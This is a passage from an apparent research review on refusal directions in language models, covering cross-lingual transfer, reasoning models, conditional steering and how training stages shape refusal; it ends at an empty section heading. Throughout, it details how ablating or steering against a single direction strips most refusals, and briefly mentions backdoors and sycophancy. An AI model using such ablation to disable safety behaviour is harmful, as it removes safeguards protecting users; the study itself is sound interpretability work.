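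*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) also finds that harmfulness often remains decodable in languages where models refuse less often, though the projections are smaller than in well-resourced languages. The paper describes the problem as a failure to act on a representation that is present, but notes that some languages may need a better representation first.

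All the directions that Wang and colleagues applied across languages came from safety-aligned languages. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated their method with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik in Qwen2.5 14B. Before any intervention, the model answered 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. When a model already answers 92% of requests, ablation can raise the rate by at most 8 points, so Ivanova calculated how much of the available room each ablation used:

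Δ = (rate after − rate before)/(1 − rate before)

For the English direction, Δ was nearly 1 in Belarusian, 0.81 in Bashkir and 0.89 in Tajik. The model's refusals in Bashkir and Tajik therefore mostly depended on the same direction as in English. But these two estimates are based on few cases, since the model had refused only about 70 of the 572 requests in Bashkir and 46 in Tajik.

Transfer the other way was much weaker. Ablating the Bashkir direction barely changed the share of harmful requests answered in English, which was 5.9%. In Bashkir, the share fell from 87.9% to 72.2%, although ablation was expected to raise it. Ivanova concludes that directions from strongly misaligned languages do not reliably change refusal in any language. That is too strong for Tajik, because ablating its direction raised the share in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%, a Δ of 0.63.

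The Bashkir direction is probably poor partly because difference-in-means can find a decision to refuse only if the model refuses harmful prompts more often than harmless ones. When the model answers nearly everything, the two averages differ mainly in subject matter. The choice of layer may also contribute. Ivanova took the directions at layer 30, where the Bashkir and English directions were almost perpendicular, but their similarity peaked around layers 35 to 40. A direction taken there might transfer better.

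Ivanova tested one model. She is not a native speaker of any of the three languages, and she checked the machine translations through related languages. A bad translation can make a harmful request harmless or unintelligible. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) may help with this by pairing each literal translation with a culturally adapted version that keeps the harmful intent, and comparing both with the English refusal direction.

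### Models that reason before answering

An ordinary chat model has to begin either an answer or a refusal with its first token. A reasoning model first writes a chain of thought, often hundreds of words long, and whether it will refuse could be determined at any point in that chain. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025, revised 2026) studied four reasoning models in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* Three were small distilled models from DeepSeek and Qwen, meaning they were trained to imitate a larger model's outputs. The fourth was GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to reason about safety rules.

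The researchers generated five chains of thought for each of 1,946 harmful or borderline prompts, then five answers from each chain. They scored every answer from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. Suppose a prompt has two chains, and every answer from one scores 0 while every answer from the other scores 1. The standard deviation over all the answers is 0.5, but within each chain it is 0. A large gap between these two numbers means the outcome depends on which chain the model happened to write.

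Fixing the chain substantially reduced the variation in all four models. In GPT-OSS-20B, the average standard deviation within a chain was only 0.003. This is causal evidence that the chain affects the outcome, because the model's activations on the prompt are identical in every run, and only the tokens sampled afterwards can make the outcomes differ. For many prompts, though, the model refused regardless of what it wrote in the chain, which is compatible with the decision having been made earlier.

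To find where in a chain of reasoning the model's compliance is decided, Yamaguchi and colleagues kept progressively more sentences of the chain and let the model rewrite the rest. They used the 32 prompts per model for which the choice of chain mattered most. In the distilled Llama model, the first sentence often decided whether the model complied. For one prompt, two opening sentences with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00. The same sentences had broadly similar effects in a Qwen model distilled from the same teacher. In GPT-OSS-20B, the outcome was decided more gradually. The researchers suggest that distillation may teach a model the form of deliberation without its full function, but GPT-OSS-20B also differs from the Llama model in size and design.

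The researchers then computed two refusal directions for each model, one from the template tokens at the end of the prompt and one from all the tokens of the chain of thought. The cosine similarity between the two was generally low. Over 487 test prompts, ablation reduced refusals in every model, for example from 60.0% to about 8% in Qwen3 8B. Ablation worked much less consistently on the 24 prompts that all four models had always refused, where average compliance scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.89 depending on the model and the direction. These figures may slightly overstate the effect because the researchers used some of the test prompts to choose the layer for each direction.

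Reblitz-Richardson found no direction whose ablation stopped GPT-OSS-20B's refusals, but here ablation reduced them from 93.4% to 7.0% or less. The difference between ablating and subtracting therefore can't fully explain the earlier disagreement about this model, and the way each study found its direction probably matters.

Ablation reduced general ability more than in the original experiment, where most scores barely changed. Scores on difficult mathematics, science and reasoning tests typically fell by 5–30% of their value before ablation. The two experiments used different tests, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The direction used here also came from whole chains of thought. A chain that leads to a refusal can stop early, while one that leads to an answer has to work through the task. The difference between their mean activations may therefore include some activity the model needs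 for reasoning in general.

*Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of the activations from the effect of the written text in the distilled Llama model. Steering against refusal reversed it in 39% of cases when the original chain of thought stayed in place, in 70% when the chain was removed, and in 94% when the model wrote a new chain under steering. After the steering stopped, the new chain alone preserved 48% of this last effect. The model can therefore write a decision into its chain and be influenced by it when it reads the chain again. A direction that controls refusal at one point may fail to do so later because the chain already contains the opposite decision.

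### Steering only when a condition holds

Conditional activation steering puts the condition outside the model. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* uses a condition vector c, which identifies a class of prompts, and a behaviour vector v, which induces refusal. The method changes an activation h to

h′ = h + f(s)·αv, where s = cos(h, projection of h onto c)

If s passes a threshold θ, the function f is 1 and the method adds the behaviour vector during the rest of the run. Otherwise, f is 0 and the model runs unchanged.

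If c has length 1, the formula for s reduces to |c·h|/|h|. For c = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (4, 0, 3), this is 2.4/5 = 0.48, and −h gives the same value. The score measures how much of the activation lies along the line through c, in either direction. This is why a search has to choose whether the condition means "above θ" or "below θ", as well as the threshold θ and the layer. In Hermes 2 Pro, for example, the search identified harmful prompts by a score below 0.048 at layer 7.

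The researchers computed the condition vector for harm from 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts in 45 categories and an equal number of harmless ones. They averaged the activations over all the tokens of each prompt and took the axis along which these averages varied most. On new prompts, the method raised refusals of harmful requests from 45.8% to 90.7% in Qwen 1.5 Chat and from 19.3% to 83.3% in Hermes 2 Pro. Refusals of harmless requests rose by only 2.2 and 1.4 percentage points. Adding the behaviour vector without a condition made the models refuse both harmful and harmless requests.

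Hermes 2 Pro rarely refused on its own, yet its activations already separated most harmful prompts from harmless ones, and it could already produce refusals. It lacked a strong link between the two, which the researchers supplied with one threshold. However, the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts, so the condition vector may partly detect the collections' style. The experiment also doesn't show that the model itself would use that vector to determine its behavior.

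Combining conditions with "or" can make the model refuse, for instance, both hate speech and requests for legal opinions. Reversing the comparison makes the model refuse everything outside a chosen category. This worked better for hate speech than for legal opinions, probably because legal questions are more similar to other prompts. Removing some refusals while adding others was generally less effective, because the rules could conflict.

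Later methods replace the all-or-nothing switch with finer control. *GAPS* (2026) steers each coordinate of the activation only while its current value looks more like the unwanted behaviour than the desired one. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) uses a classifier to detect prompts about shutting the model down, then tries up to five steering strengths and uses the smallest that changes the response enough. Other studies use the original method as a baseline. In *C-ΔΘ* (2026), for instance, the baseline checks the condition only in early layers and only while the model reads the prompt, so it cannot respond to a decision the model makes later in a chain of thought.

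### Causal in one context, gated in another

A direction can pass every causal test in one context and have little effect in another because a different variable controls the path to the behaviour. If a model refuses when the projection r·x exceeds a threshold, context can change the projection itself, as a less-resourced language seems to do, or change how later layers use it, as Zhong and Li propose for personas. Measuring the projection helps to tell these apart. If it is unusually low when refusal fails, the problem arises in earlier layers, but if it is normal, later layers must be using it differently or another signal must be overriding it.

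Ablation and steering can also generalise differently. In Ivanova's experiment, ablating the English direction removed most of the few refusals that remained in Bashkir and Tajik. Adding the same direction still left the model answering 41% of harmful requests in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. The English direction was therefore nearly necessary for refusal in these languages, but far from sufficient at the strength she used. Evidence that a direction is general has to cover both interventions in each context.

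## What pretraining supplies and what post-training adds

Developers train models to refuse through both imitation and preference comparisons, so the refusal direction could come from either stage. The base model could also have had it already.

The 13 models in the original sample allow a rough comparison of training methods. Arditi and colleagues classify the Qwen and Yi models as aligned by fine-tuning, and the Gemma and Llama models as aligned by preference optimization. Both groups had a working refusal direction. If this classification is right, a refusal direction can form without preference training.

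The comparison can't rule out an effect of preference training. The two groups came from different developers, who used different pretraining text and refusal examples, and these differences could hide such an effect. The preference-trained models had also been trained on example answers. Llama 2, for instance, was first fine-tuned on safe demonstrations, so its refusal direction may have formed then. Separating the effects of the stages requires measuring the direction in one model after each stage, or training copies of the model that differ in only one stage.

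### The chat model's direction in its base model

A chat model starts from the weights of its base model, so the base model may already have the refusal direction. In an appendix, Arditi and colleagues ran harmful and harmless instructions through four chat models and their base models. They then measured the cosine similarity between the activation at the last token and the chat model's refusal direction. In both kinds of model, the similarity was high for harmful instructions and low for harmless ones. They concluded that safety training puts an existing representation to a new use rather than building the direction from scratch.

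That representation may be one of harm rather than refusal. The input to the base models was only an instruction followed by a line break, with nothing to indicate that an assistant would reply. The appendix also assumes that base models do not refuse harmful requests. If so, the high cosine cannot reflect a decision to refuse, and the direction must track harm or something that accompanies it, such as alarming vocabulary. The appendix reports no ablation or steering experiments on the base models, which might have shown whether the direction affects their behaviour.

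An experiment posted on an online forum later in 2024 found that base models also refuse some harmful instructions. The researchers gave 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and to the chat models built on them. They put each instruction into a template as a user's message, and the model completed the assistant's reply. On average, the base models refused 48% of the instructions and the chat models refused 90%. The researchers identified refusals by their opening phrases, so these figures may include replies in which the model only said it didn't know.

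They then used 32 pairs of instructions to compute one refusal direction from each base model and another from its chat version, and applied both to the base model. Adding the direction raised the refusal rate for harmful requests above 88% and also made the base models refuse harmless requests. In Qwen and Gemma, ablating it removed nearly all refusals. The researchers concluded that chat training had mostly strengthened a refusal mechanism that these two models already had.

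LLaMA 1 was different. Its base model refused about half of the harmful requests, and ablation did not stop these refusals. Steering with the base model's own direction often produced what the researchers call "incompetent refusals", in which the model claims not to understand the request or to be unable to help. In Vicuna, the chat model built on LLaMA 1, ablating Vicuna's direction suppressed refusal, but ablating the base model's direction did not. Chat training may therefore have changed the mechanism more in this model. However, LLaMA 1 sometimes only repeated the instruction, so its limited ability may also explain the difference.

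### Leaked transcripts and the role of the assistant

Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 came out after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so their pretraining text may include conversations in which ChatGPT refuses a request. A model trained on such text would learn to predict refusals. In that case, the base model's refusal mechanism would come indirectly from ChatGPT's post-training.

Readers of the forum post pointed out other ways these base models differ from models trained on plain web text. The technical report for Qwen2, the successor to Qwen 1.5, says that its developers used earlier Qwen models to generate pretraining data and included instruction data. Qwen 1.5's developers have not disclosed enough to show whether they did the same. Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's pretraining data, which could make harmful replies less likely. The researchers acknowledged that such practices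 blur the line between base and chat models.

The LLaMA 1 base model also refused, even though its web text dates from before ChatGPT's release, so leaked ChatGPT transcripts cannot be the only reason that base models refuse. They may still explain why the base versions of Qwen and Gemma often sounded like chat models when they refused, while LLaMA 1's refusals were short and blunt.

The discussion under the post also reports a check on Pythia 12B, which was trained on the Pile, a text collection from 2020. With a plain template that labels the two speakers "User" and "Assistant", the model refused 13% of harmful requests. With Vicuna's system prompt, which describes a helpful and polite assistant but does not mention harm or refusal, it refused all of them, though many of these refusals were incompetent. The 48% average in the main experiment therefore depends heavily on the prompts and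 is not a fixed property of base models.

One commenter suggested that a base model predicts what a certain kind of speaker would say, so it would predict less scrupulous answers from a "henchman" than from an assistant. Another suggestion in the discussion was that base models learn to refuse from people online, who very often write that they can't help because they don't know how. Both suggestions could be right, in which case a base model's tendency to refuse would depend on who seems to be answering as well as on the request. Post-training could then increase refusals partly by making the assistant the default speaker.

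### Truthfulness and refusal after post-training

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) found that post-training leaves a model's truthfulness direction almost unchanged but alters its refusal direction. Their main comparison was between the Llama 3.1 8B base model, a version with only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and Meta's Instruct model, which had full post-training.

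The truthfulness direction was the difference between the mean activations for true statements and for false ones, such as the claim that Paris is in China. The directions were very similar in all three models. A probe built from the base model's activations could also classify statements from the Instruct model's activations. Across six datasets, its accuracy ranged from 2.3 points below to 3.8 points above that of the Instruct model's own probe.

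The base model's truthfulness direction also steered the Instruct model about as well as the Instruct model's own direction. Du and colleagues measured the difference between the model's probabilities of judging a statement "TRUE" and "FALSE". For false statements, they added the direction and divided the resulting increase in this difference by the largest possible increase, as Ivanova's Δ does for answered requests. An effect of 1 would mean the model had become certain that the false statements were true. They used a matching formula for steering true statements towards "FALSE". The two directions' effects differed by at most 0.04 on any dataset. On statements about cities, the effect was 0.90 for the base direction and 0.88 for the Instruct model's own.

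Refusal directions transferred much less well. Du and colleagues report very low cosine similarities between the base model's refusal direction and those of the two post-trained models. The table shows how many of 100 harmful requests the Llama models refused when the researchers ablated each direction, and how many of 100 harmless requests they refused when the researchers added it.

| Model | Source of the direction | Harmful requests refused after ablation | Harmless requests refused after addition |
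|---|---|---|---|
| Base | No intervention | 21% | 1% |
| Base | Base | 17% | 59% |
| SFT | No intervention | 99% | 1% |
| SFT | SFT | 79% | 100% |
| SFT | Base | 99% | 85% |
| Instruct | No intervention | 98% | 0% |
| Instruct | Instruct | 1% | 100% |
| Instruct | SFT | 36% | 98% |
| Instruct | Base | 95% | 8% |

The base direction had almost no effect on the Instruct model. In the SFT model, ablating it changed nothing, but adding it made the model refuse 85% of harmless requests. Du and colleagues suggest that the SFT model is generally easier to push into refusing, and that DPO may have reduced this tendency in the Instruct model. But Meta did not build the Instruct model from this SFT model, which other researchers trained from the same base on a public dataset called Tulu 3. The difference between the two models could therefore come from their training data as much as from DPO.

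The base direction was also unlikely to control refusal in another model, because it barely affected refusal in its own. The Llama base model refused only 21% of harmful requests, and ablating the direction reduced this only to 17%. Like the Bashkir direction in Ivanova's experiment, a direction from a model that refuses so rarely probably reflects mostly something other than refusal.

The method may also exaggerate the contrast with truthfulness. For truthfulness, the researchers used the same layer and token position in all three Llama models. For refusal, they chose the best position for each model separately. They used the fourth-last token in the base model, the second-last in the SFT model and the last in the Instruct model. The base model also had a different prompt template. Some of the gap between the refusal directions may therefore reflect differences between tokens rather than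 changes made by training.

In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, the base and chat directions came from the same layer and token position, so different positions can't explain the results. In Gemma's chat model, ablating the base direction reduced refusals only from 98% to 87%, while ablating the chat direction eliminated them. In Qwen's chat model, ablating the base direction reduced refusals from 85% to 13%, nearly as low as the 4% from ablating the chat direction. Adding the base direction worked less well, raising Qwen's refusals of harmless requests from 3% to 27%, compared with 68% for the chat direction. The paper counts both models as failures of transfer, but in Qwen this is true only of addition.

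Du and colleagues also tested whether entropy neurons explain why base and post-trained models often differ in confidence. These neurons make a model's predictions more or less certain without much effect on which token it ranks first. For each model, they picked out ten such neurons in the last layer. In five pairs of base and post-trained models, the two models shared eight to ten of these neurons, and the weights of the shared ones had barely changed. The researchers concluded that entropy neurons do not explain the difference in confidence. However, they compared the neurons' output weights and not how strongly the neurons activate on real prompts, so they did not show that the neurons behave identically.

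### Why a direction might transfer only one way

The forum experiment and the work by Du and colleagues mostly tested different things, though their findings seem to conflict on whether post-training reuses the base model's refusal mechanism. The forum experiment applied chat directions to base models, while Du and colleagues applied base directions to post-trained models. Du and colleagues conclude that refusal directions transfer only from post-trained models to base models, and they cite the forum experiment for that transfer.

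One-way transfer does not require two separate mechanisms. As an illustration, suppose the base model refuses when the projection onto a direction b exceeds 4, and the chat model refuses when the projection onto r exceeds 4. Suppose also that the cosine between b and r is 0.6, and that each model's activation for a harmful request lies along its own direction. Ablating a direction that has cosine c with the one in use leaves this fraction of the original projection:

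1 − c² = 1 − 0.36 = 0.64

If the request has a projection of 5 in the base model, ablating r reduces it to 3.2, and the model stops refusing. If post-training has raised the projection to 10 in the chat model, ablating b reduces it to 6.4, and the model still refuses. The two directions overlap equally in both cases, but the chat model starts much further above its refusal threshold.

This could explain Gemma's results, but probably not those of Llama 3.1 8B, where the cosine was very low. With a cosine of 0.1, ablation would leave 99% of the original projection whether the direction came from the base model or the Instruct model. Neither study tested Llama's Instruct direction in its base model, so Llama may not show one-way transfer.

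A low cosine between the base and chat directions is also compatible with the finding, in an appendix by Arditi and colleagues, that base models expressed the chat direction on harmful prompts. Suppose the chat direction is the first axis of a three-dimensional space, and the base model's mean activation on harmful prompts minus its mean on harmless ones is (2, 6, 3). This vector has length 7, so its cosine with the first axis is 2/7, or about 0.29. But harmful prompts still score 2 higher than harmless ones along the first axis on average, which is enough to separate them if each group varies little. A base model can therefore contain the signal that the chat model uses for refusal, even if its difference in means points mostly in other directions.

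### Harmfulness directions during pretraining

In *Harmfulness Directions in OLMo*, Maruyama and Pace followed OLMo 3 7B through 39 checkpoints saved during training, from random weights to the finished chat model. At each checkpoint, they computed a difference in means between harmless prompts and prompts from each of seven categories of harm, such as violence and privacy violations. They used this contrast to look for a representation of harm rather than of refusal.

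The directions changed gradually within each training stage and more sharply between stages. The largest change in every category came between the base model and the SFT checkpoint, and the new directions then stayed similar through DPO and the final stage. Maruyama and Pace caution that they don't know how many training steps separate the base and SFT checkpoints, so the size of that change may partly reflect the amount of training.

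They also found that probe scores can be misleading about when a model learns a concept. They measured the directions by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores were already high at the first checkpoints, when the model had learned almost nothing, probably because the direction responded to words that are common in one set of prompts and rare in the other. After a language model rewrote the test prompts with different vocabulary, some early scores fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. Scores at the first checkpoint came close to chance only when the harmless prompts were edited versions of the harmful ones with the same structure.

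This warning also applies to the base-model appendix. Its harmful and harmless instructions came from different collections, so base models could express the chat direction more strongly on harmful prompts partly because those prompts are worded differently. Repeating the measurement on an untrained model, or with prompts matched for wording and structure, would help to separate the effect of wording from that of harmfulness.

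Steering gives better evidence that pretraining contributes something the finished model can use. Maruyama and Pace applied directions from several checkpoints to the finished chat model, which without steering refused about 31% of a balanced mix of harmful and harmless prompts. The earliest directions made its output incoherent or had no reliable effect. Directions from about step 100,000 of pretraining onwards changed refusal modestly in the expected way, and post-training directions were much more effective. Adding a harmfulness direction could bring refusals close to 100%, but subtracting one reduced them only modestly. This fits the earlier evidence that harmfulness is only one input to refusal.

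### Imitation and preference training in OLMo

The public intermediate versions of the OLMo models help separate the effects of the later training stages. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes OLMo 2's post-training, which follows the Tulu 3 recipe and has the same three stages as Olmo 3's.

In *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, Labunets (2026) computed a refusal direction for each released version of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, using 60 harmful prompts. The base model rarely refused, and ablating its direction made almost no difference. The SFT version refused nearly all the prompts, and ablation reduced its refusals. The directions from the SFT version onward were closely aligned with the final one and similar in length. This model therefore had a working refusal direction before preference training began.

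But ablation reduced refusals much more in the DPO and later versions than in the SFT version. Du and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama models. Ablating the SFT model's own direction reduced refusals only from 99% to 79%, while ablating the Instruct model's reduced them from 98% to 1%. One possible explanation is that imitation teaches a model to refuse in several partly redundant ways, and preference training makes refusal depend more heavily on one of them.

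The SFT direction seems to have been a reasonable estimate, because ablating it in Llama's Instruct model reduced refusals from 98% to 36%, a much larger effect than in the model it came from. This suggests that the SFT model could refuse in some other way without that direction. However, this may not be typical of imitation training. The OLMo and Llama SFT models learned from versions of the same Tulu 3 data, so they may share a quirk of that dataset. According to Arditi and colleagues, the Qwen and Yi models in the original sample had no preference training, yet ablation sharply reduced their refusals. Labunets also warns that the OLMo versions differ in data and training objective, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of any one stage.

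### Preference training can also weaken refusal

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) use a controlled experiment to test how pretraining and preference training affect refusal, although they measure only behaviour. They made six copies of an early checkpoint of OLMo 2 1B and trained each on another 500 million tokens from a different source, such as ordinary web text, mathematics or safety text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of those drafts. All six copies then had the same supervised fine-tuning, which included refusals, and the same DPO training on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset.

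After supervised fine-tuning, the copies refused harmful requests at almost the same rate. DPO then reduced refusal by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text copy and by 24.0 in the safety-text copy. The largest drops, 51.9 and 35.7 points, were on the harmful questions in XSTest. So preference training can undo much of the refusal learned in supervised fine-tuning when the preference data are mostly about other things. Labunets saw no comparable loss in the released OLMo 2 model, which kept refusing nearly all harmful prompts after DPO. The two experiments used different preference data and test prompts.

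The safety text's effect did not show up in refusal rates until DPO. Lu and colleagues also found that the text protected refusal only when it came last in pretraining, and that the protection nearly disappeared when the text made up a much smaller share of the model's training. The text may already have made the copies' activations differ after supervised fine-tuning. Comparing their refusal directions at that point could reveal this, but the experiment did not make that comparison.

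For the OLMo models, the evidence suggests that pretraining supplies a representation of harm, and supervised fine-tuning connects it to refusal and produces most of the behaviour. In Olmo 3, too, most of the fall in unsafe answers came during supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then adjusts how often the model refuses and perhaps how much it relies on a single direction. There is less evidence about the final stage, reinforcement learning, but in OLMo 2 it left the refusal direction largely unchanged. Newer base models trained on chat transcripts may already partly connect harm to refusal before post-training.

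Refusal is therefore not a clear example of a disposition that comes from preference training. Sycophancy may be a better one. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that OLMo-3-7B's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled at the DPO stage. A direct test for refusal would train two copies of one SFT model with DPO and include refusal pairs in the training data for only one copy. If ablating a single direction then suppressed refusal much more in that copy, the preference comparisons would be the likely cause.

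## Why training might leave a single direction, and when it should not

Developers train refusal with thousands of examples on unrelated subjects, from burglary to malware, yet in many models ablating one direction suppresses most refusals. This may be because training only connects a feature the model already had to a new response. Refusals also tend to begin with the same words, so training may push the activations the same way for every harmful request. Or the result may come partly from the methods researchers use to look for directions. All three explanations could be true of refusal at once, but they lead to different predictions about honesty, sycophancy and other dispositions.

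### Reusing an existing feature

Base models already represent harm to some extent, so safety training could leave that representation in place and link it to refusal, which should take few examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), summarising work by Bianchi and colleagues (2023), reports that when about 5% of the fine-tuning examples are refusals, the model often gives safe answers to about 95% of toxic prompts. A model that had to learn from scratch what counts as harmful would probably need more. This shows that refusal is easy to learn, but not that the model represents it along a single direction.

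Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, offer a reason why existing features would be directions. They treat language as the product of yes-or-no concepts. The phrase "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal but leaves its gender open, so "king" and "queen" are both possible. Their simplified model has one vector f(x) for each context x and one vector g(y) for each next token y. It combines them with the formula that language models use at the last layer:

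p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / (sum of exp(f(x)·g(w)) over all tokens w)

In this model, gender is linear if g(king) − g(queen) is parallel to g(man) − g(woman). Jiang and colleagues prove that this happens under two sets of conditions. The first set concerns contexts that leave gender open. The log-odds of "king" against "queen" in a context x are f(x)·(g(king) − g(queen)), because the sum in the formula cancels. If the model has learned that these odds match those of "man" against "woman" in every such context, the two difference vectors must agree in all the directions spanned by the vectors f(x) for those contexts.

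The other proof concerns contexts that do determine the gender, where the wrong word should have a probability near zero. Gradient descent can push that probability towards zero only by lengthening the difference vectors. As they grow, they all turn towards the direction that separates male contexts from female ones by the widest margin. The proof assumes fixed context vectors and a simplified loss, but experiments with simulated data and with LLaMA-2 confirmed some of the theory's predictions.

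If a model has a concept for whether a speaker declines or complies, the theory suggests that pretraining will tend to make it linear, whatever the network's architecture. Concepts with more than two values may be different. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) questions the claim that every feature lies along a line, and searches for features that need several dimensions. One example is the circle of weekdays. If the seven days are evenly spaced on it, the vector that turns Monday into Tuesday would push Friday back towards Thursday. A disposition that relies on such a feature could have a simple structure but no single direction.

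In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO, a form of preference training, to make GPT-2 medium, a small base model, produce less toxic text, and examined what the training changed inside the model. Each neuron in the model's MLPs has a key vector k and a value vector v. The neuron adds v to the residual stream, scaled by a number that depends on k·x, so it has a large effect only when the activation x points along k. The researchers trained a probe that recognised toxic comments with 94% accuracy, then found value vectors that resemble the probe and promote insults and obscenities.

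DPO reduced the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text. Yet the weights hardly changed, and every group of them, including the toxic value vectors, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original. Many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a consistent shift in the residual stream, which moved activations away from the keys of the toxic neurons. DPO had left these neurons in place and reduced their activation, and lengthening the keys of just seven of them returned toxicity to 0.458.

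This result is consistent with reuse, but the training data may have made a linear shift more likely. The researchers generated the toxic text in each preference pair by steering GPT-2 with their own linear probe, so the preferred and rejected texts probably differed along a direction they had chosen. They also measured the shift only on prompts that provoke toxicity. They suspect the weights changed so little because DPO penalises departures from the original model. Jain and colleagues (2023) instead found larger changes in late layers when they fine-tuned a model on synthetic tasks, so imitation and preference training may reuse features in different ways.

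*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports an even simpler change. In out-of-context reasoning, a model acts on the general implications of facts scattered through its fine-tuning data. For example, a model trained only to choose risky gambles might also start to describe itself as a risk-taker. In many published cases, fine-tuning had essentially added the same vector to the activations for every prompt, and training such a vector from scratch produced the same generalisation. A constant vector was enough even for backdoors, where a model should change its behaviour only when a trigger appears in the prompt.

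A constant vector can cause a conditional behaviour because later layers can supply the condition. Suppose a base model refuses when its projection onto r exceeds 4. Harmful requests have a projection of 3 and harmless ones a projection of 1, so the model answers both. If training adds 2r to every activation, the projections become 5 and 3, and the model refuses only the harmful requests. The base model already had the harm signal and the refusal threshold, so training only had to add a constant vector.

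Whether refusal training works like this is an open question. Wang, Engels and colleagues used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains only a small addition to each weight matrix. The addition can write along only a limited number of directions, so LoRA may favour simple changes more than full training does. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) describes a method that could be used to check other models. The method compares activations with and without fine-tuning at the last 20 tokens, takes the direction in which they differ most, and steers with that direction alone. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that such a comparison can reveal traces of training on a narrow subject.

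If reuse explains the refusal direction, other dispositions should have directions when pretraining supplies features for both the condition and the response. Politeness is likely to have one, since base models learn from a lot of polite and rude text. A goal that a developer invented, and whose trigger is rare in ordinary text, is less likely to have one, although the backdoor result is a reason not to rule it out. Reuse also predicts that the direction will exist before the model acquires the behaviour and survive if further training removes the behaviour.

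### The push from a shared opening

Most refusals begin with the same few words. We can calculate how this affects the last layer's activations during training.

Let x be the final activation at the last token of the prompt, and let u_a be the output vector of token a, which is its row in the unembedding. Without normalization, the model's probability for a is exp(u_a·x)/Z, where Z is the sum of exp(u_w·x) over all tokens w. For two possible first tokens a and b,

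log p(a) − log p(b) = (u_a·x − log Z) − (u_b·x − log Z) = (u_a − u_b)·x

The gradient of this quantity with respect to x is the direction in which a small change to x increases it fastest:

gradient = u_a − u_b

The result contains neither x nor anything else about the prompt. If the preferred answer to every harmful request begins with "I" and the rejected one with "Sure", every pair pushes the final activation in the same direction, whether the request is about burglary or malware.

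The same difference appears in DPO. For answers of one token, the loss for a pair in which a is preferred to b is

L = −log σ(m), where m = β[(log p(a) − log p(b)) − (log p_ref(a) − log p_ref(b))]

Here p_ref is the probability under a frozen copy of the original model, β is a positive constant, and σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). The frozen part does not change during training, so the push that reduces the loss is

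−(gradient of L) = β·σ(−m)·(u_a − u_b)

The prompt can change the strength of the push but not its direction, because it affects only σ(−m), which lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as the model's preference for a grows. Real answers are longer than one token, and once the two answers diverge, each has its own activations, so the simple difference applies only at the first token where they differ.

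Imitation has no rejected answer. Its gradient for the first token is

gradient of log p(a) = u_a − (average of u_w over all tokens w, weighted by p(w))

The average depends on what the model would otherwise have written, which depends on the prompt. The pushes from imitation still share u_a, but they are less uniform than those from preference pairs. This may help explain why, in the OLMo 2 and Llama models, ablation suppressed refusal more completely after preference training than after supervised fine-tuning alone, although those models also differed in other ways.

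A made-up example illustrates why it matters whether training pushes activations in the same direction. Suppose it pushes the activations of three harmful requests by (2, 0) each. The average push is (2, 0), so one shift suits all three. Now suppose three questions need honest answers that begin with different words, and the pushes are (2, 0), (−1, 1.7) and (−1, −1.7). Each push is about as long as before, but they average to zero, so no single shift helps on average and the model has to learn to move each activation differently. Honest answers often require different pushes like these, because the truthful reply to one question begins with "Yes", to another with "No" and to a third with "Paris".

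Training changes weights rather than activations, but the argument extends to a weight matrix that writes directly to the final activation. Suppose this matrix receives the vector h_i on prompt i, and the push on that prompt is c_i·d, where d = u_a − u_b. After one step of gradient descent with step size η, the matrix's output on a new input h changes by

η(s·h)d, where s is the sum of c_i·h_i over the training prompts

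The output always moves along d, by an amount that depends on how much h resembles the training inputs. Harmless examples push towards compliance, so their c_i are negative. If there are equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts and all push equally strongly, s is proportional to the difference in means between the two groups. In this idealised case, a single training step creates a linear link from a direction that represents something like harm to another that produces refusal.

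The calculation omits the normalization that models apply to the final activation before the unembedding, which makes the push depend partly on x. It also omits the later layers that the gradient must pass back through to reach an earlier one, and these can turn the gradient differently for different prompts. The calculation shows that the training signal starts out uniform, but it does not prove that the directions Arditi and colleagues studied should be single, because they excluded the last fifth of the layers when choosing them.

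If shared openings explain the refusal direction, a disposition should have a clearer direction when its preferred and rejected answers differ in a consistent way. Agreement with a user's mistake might have a clear direction, since it often begins with "You're right" where the better answer begins with a correction. Flattery about a bad poem is less likely to have one because it can start in many ways. By the same reasoning, preference training alone should not give honesty a single direction, though a model could still have one from pretraining. Researchers can test the explanation by changing the wording of refusals, which should change how much refusal depends on one direction.

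### What the search method contributes

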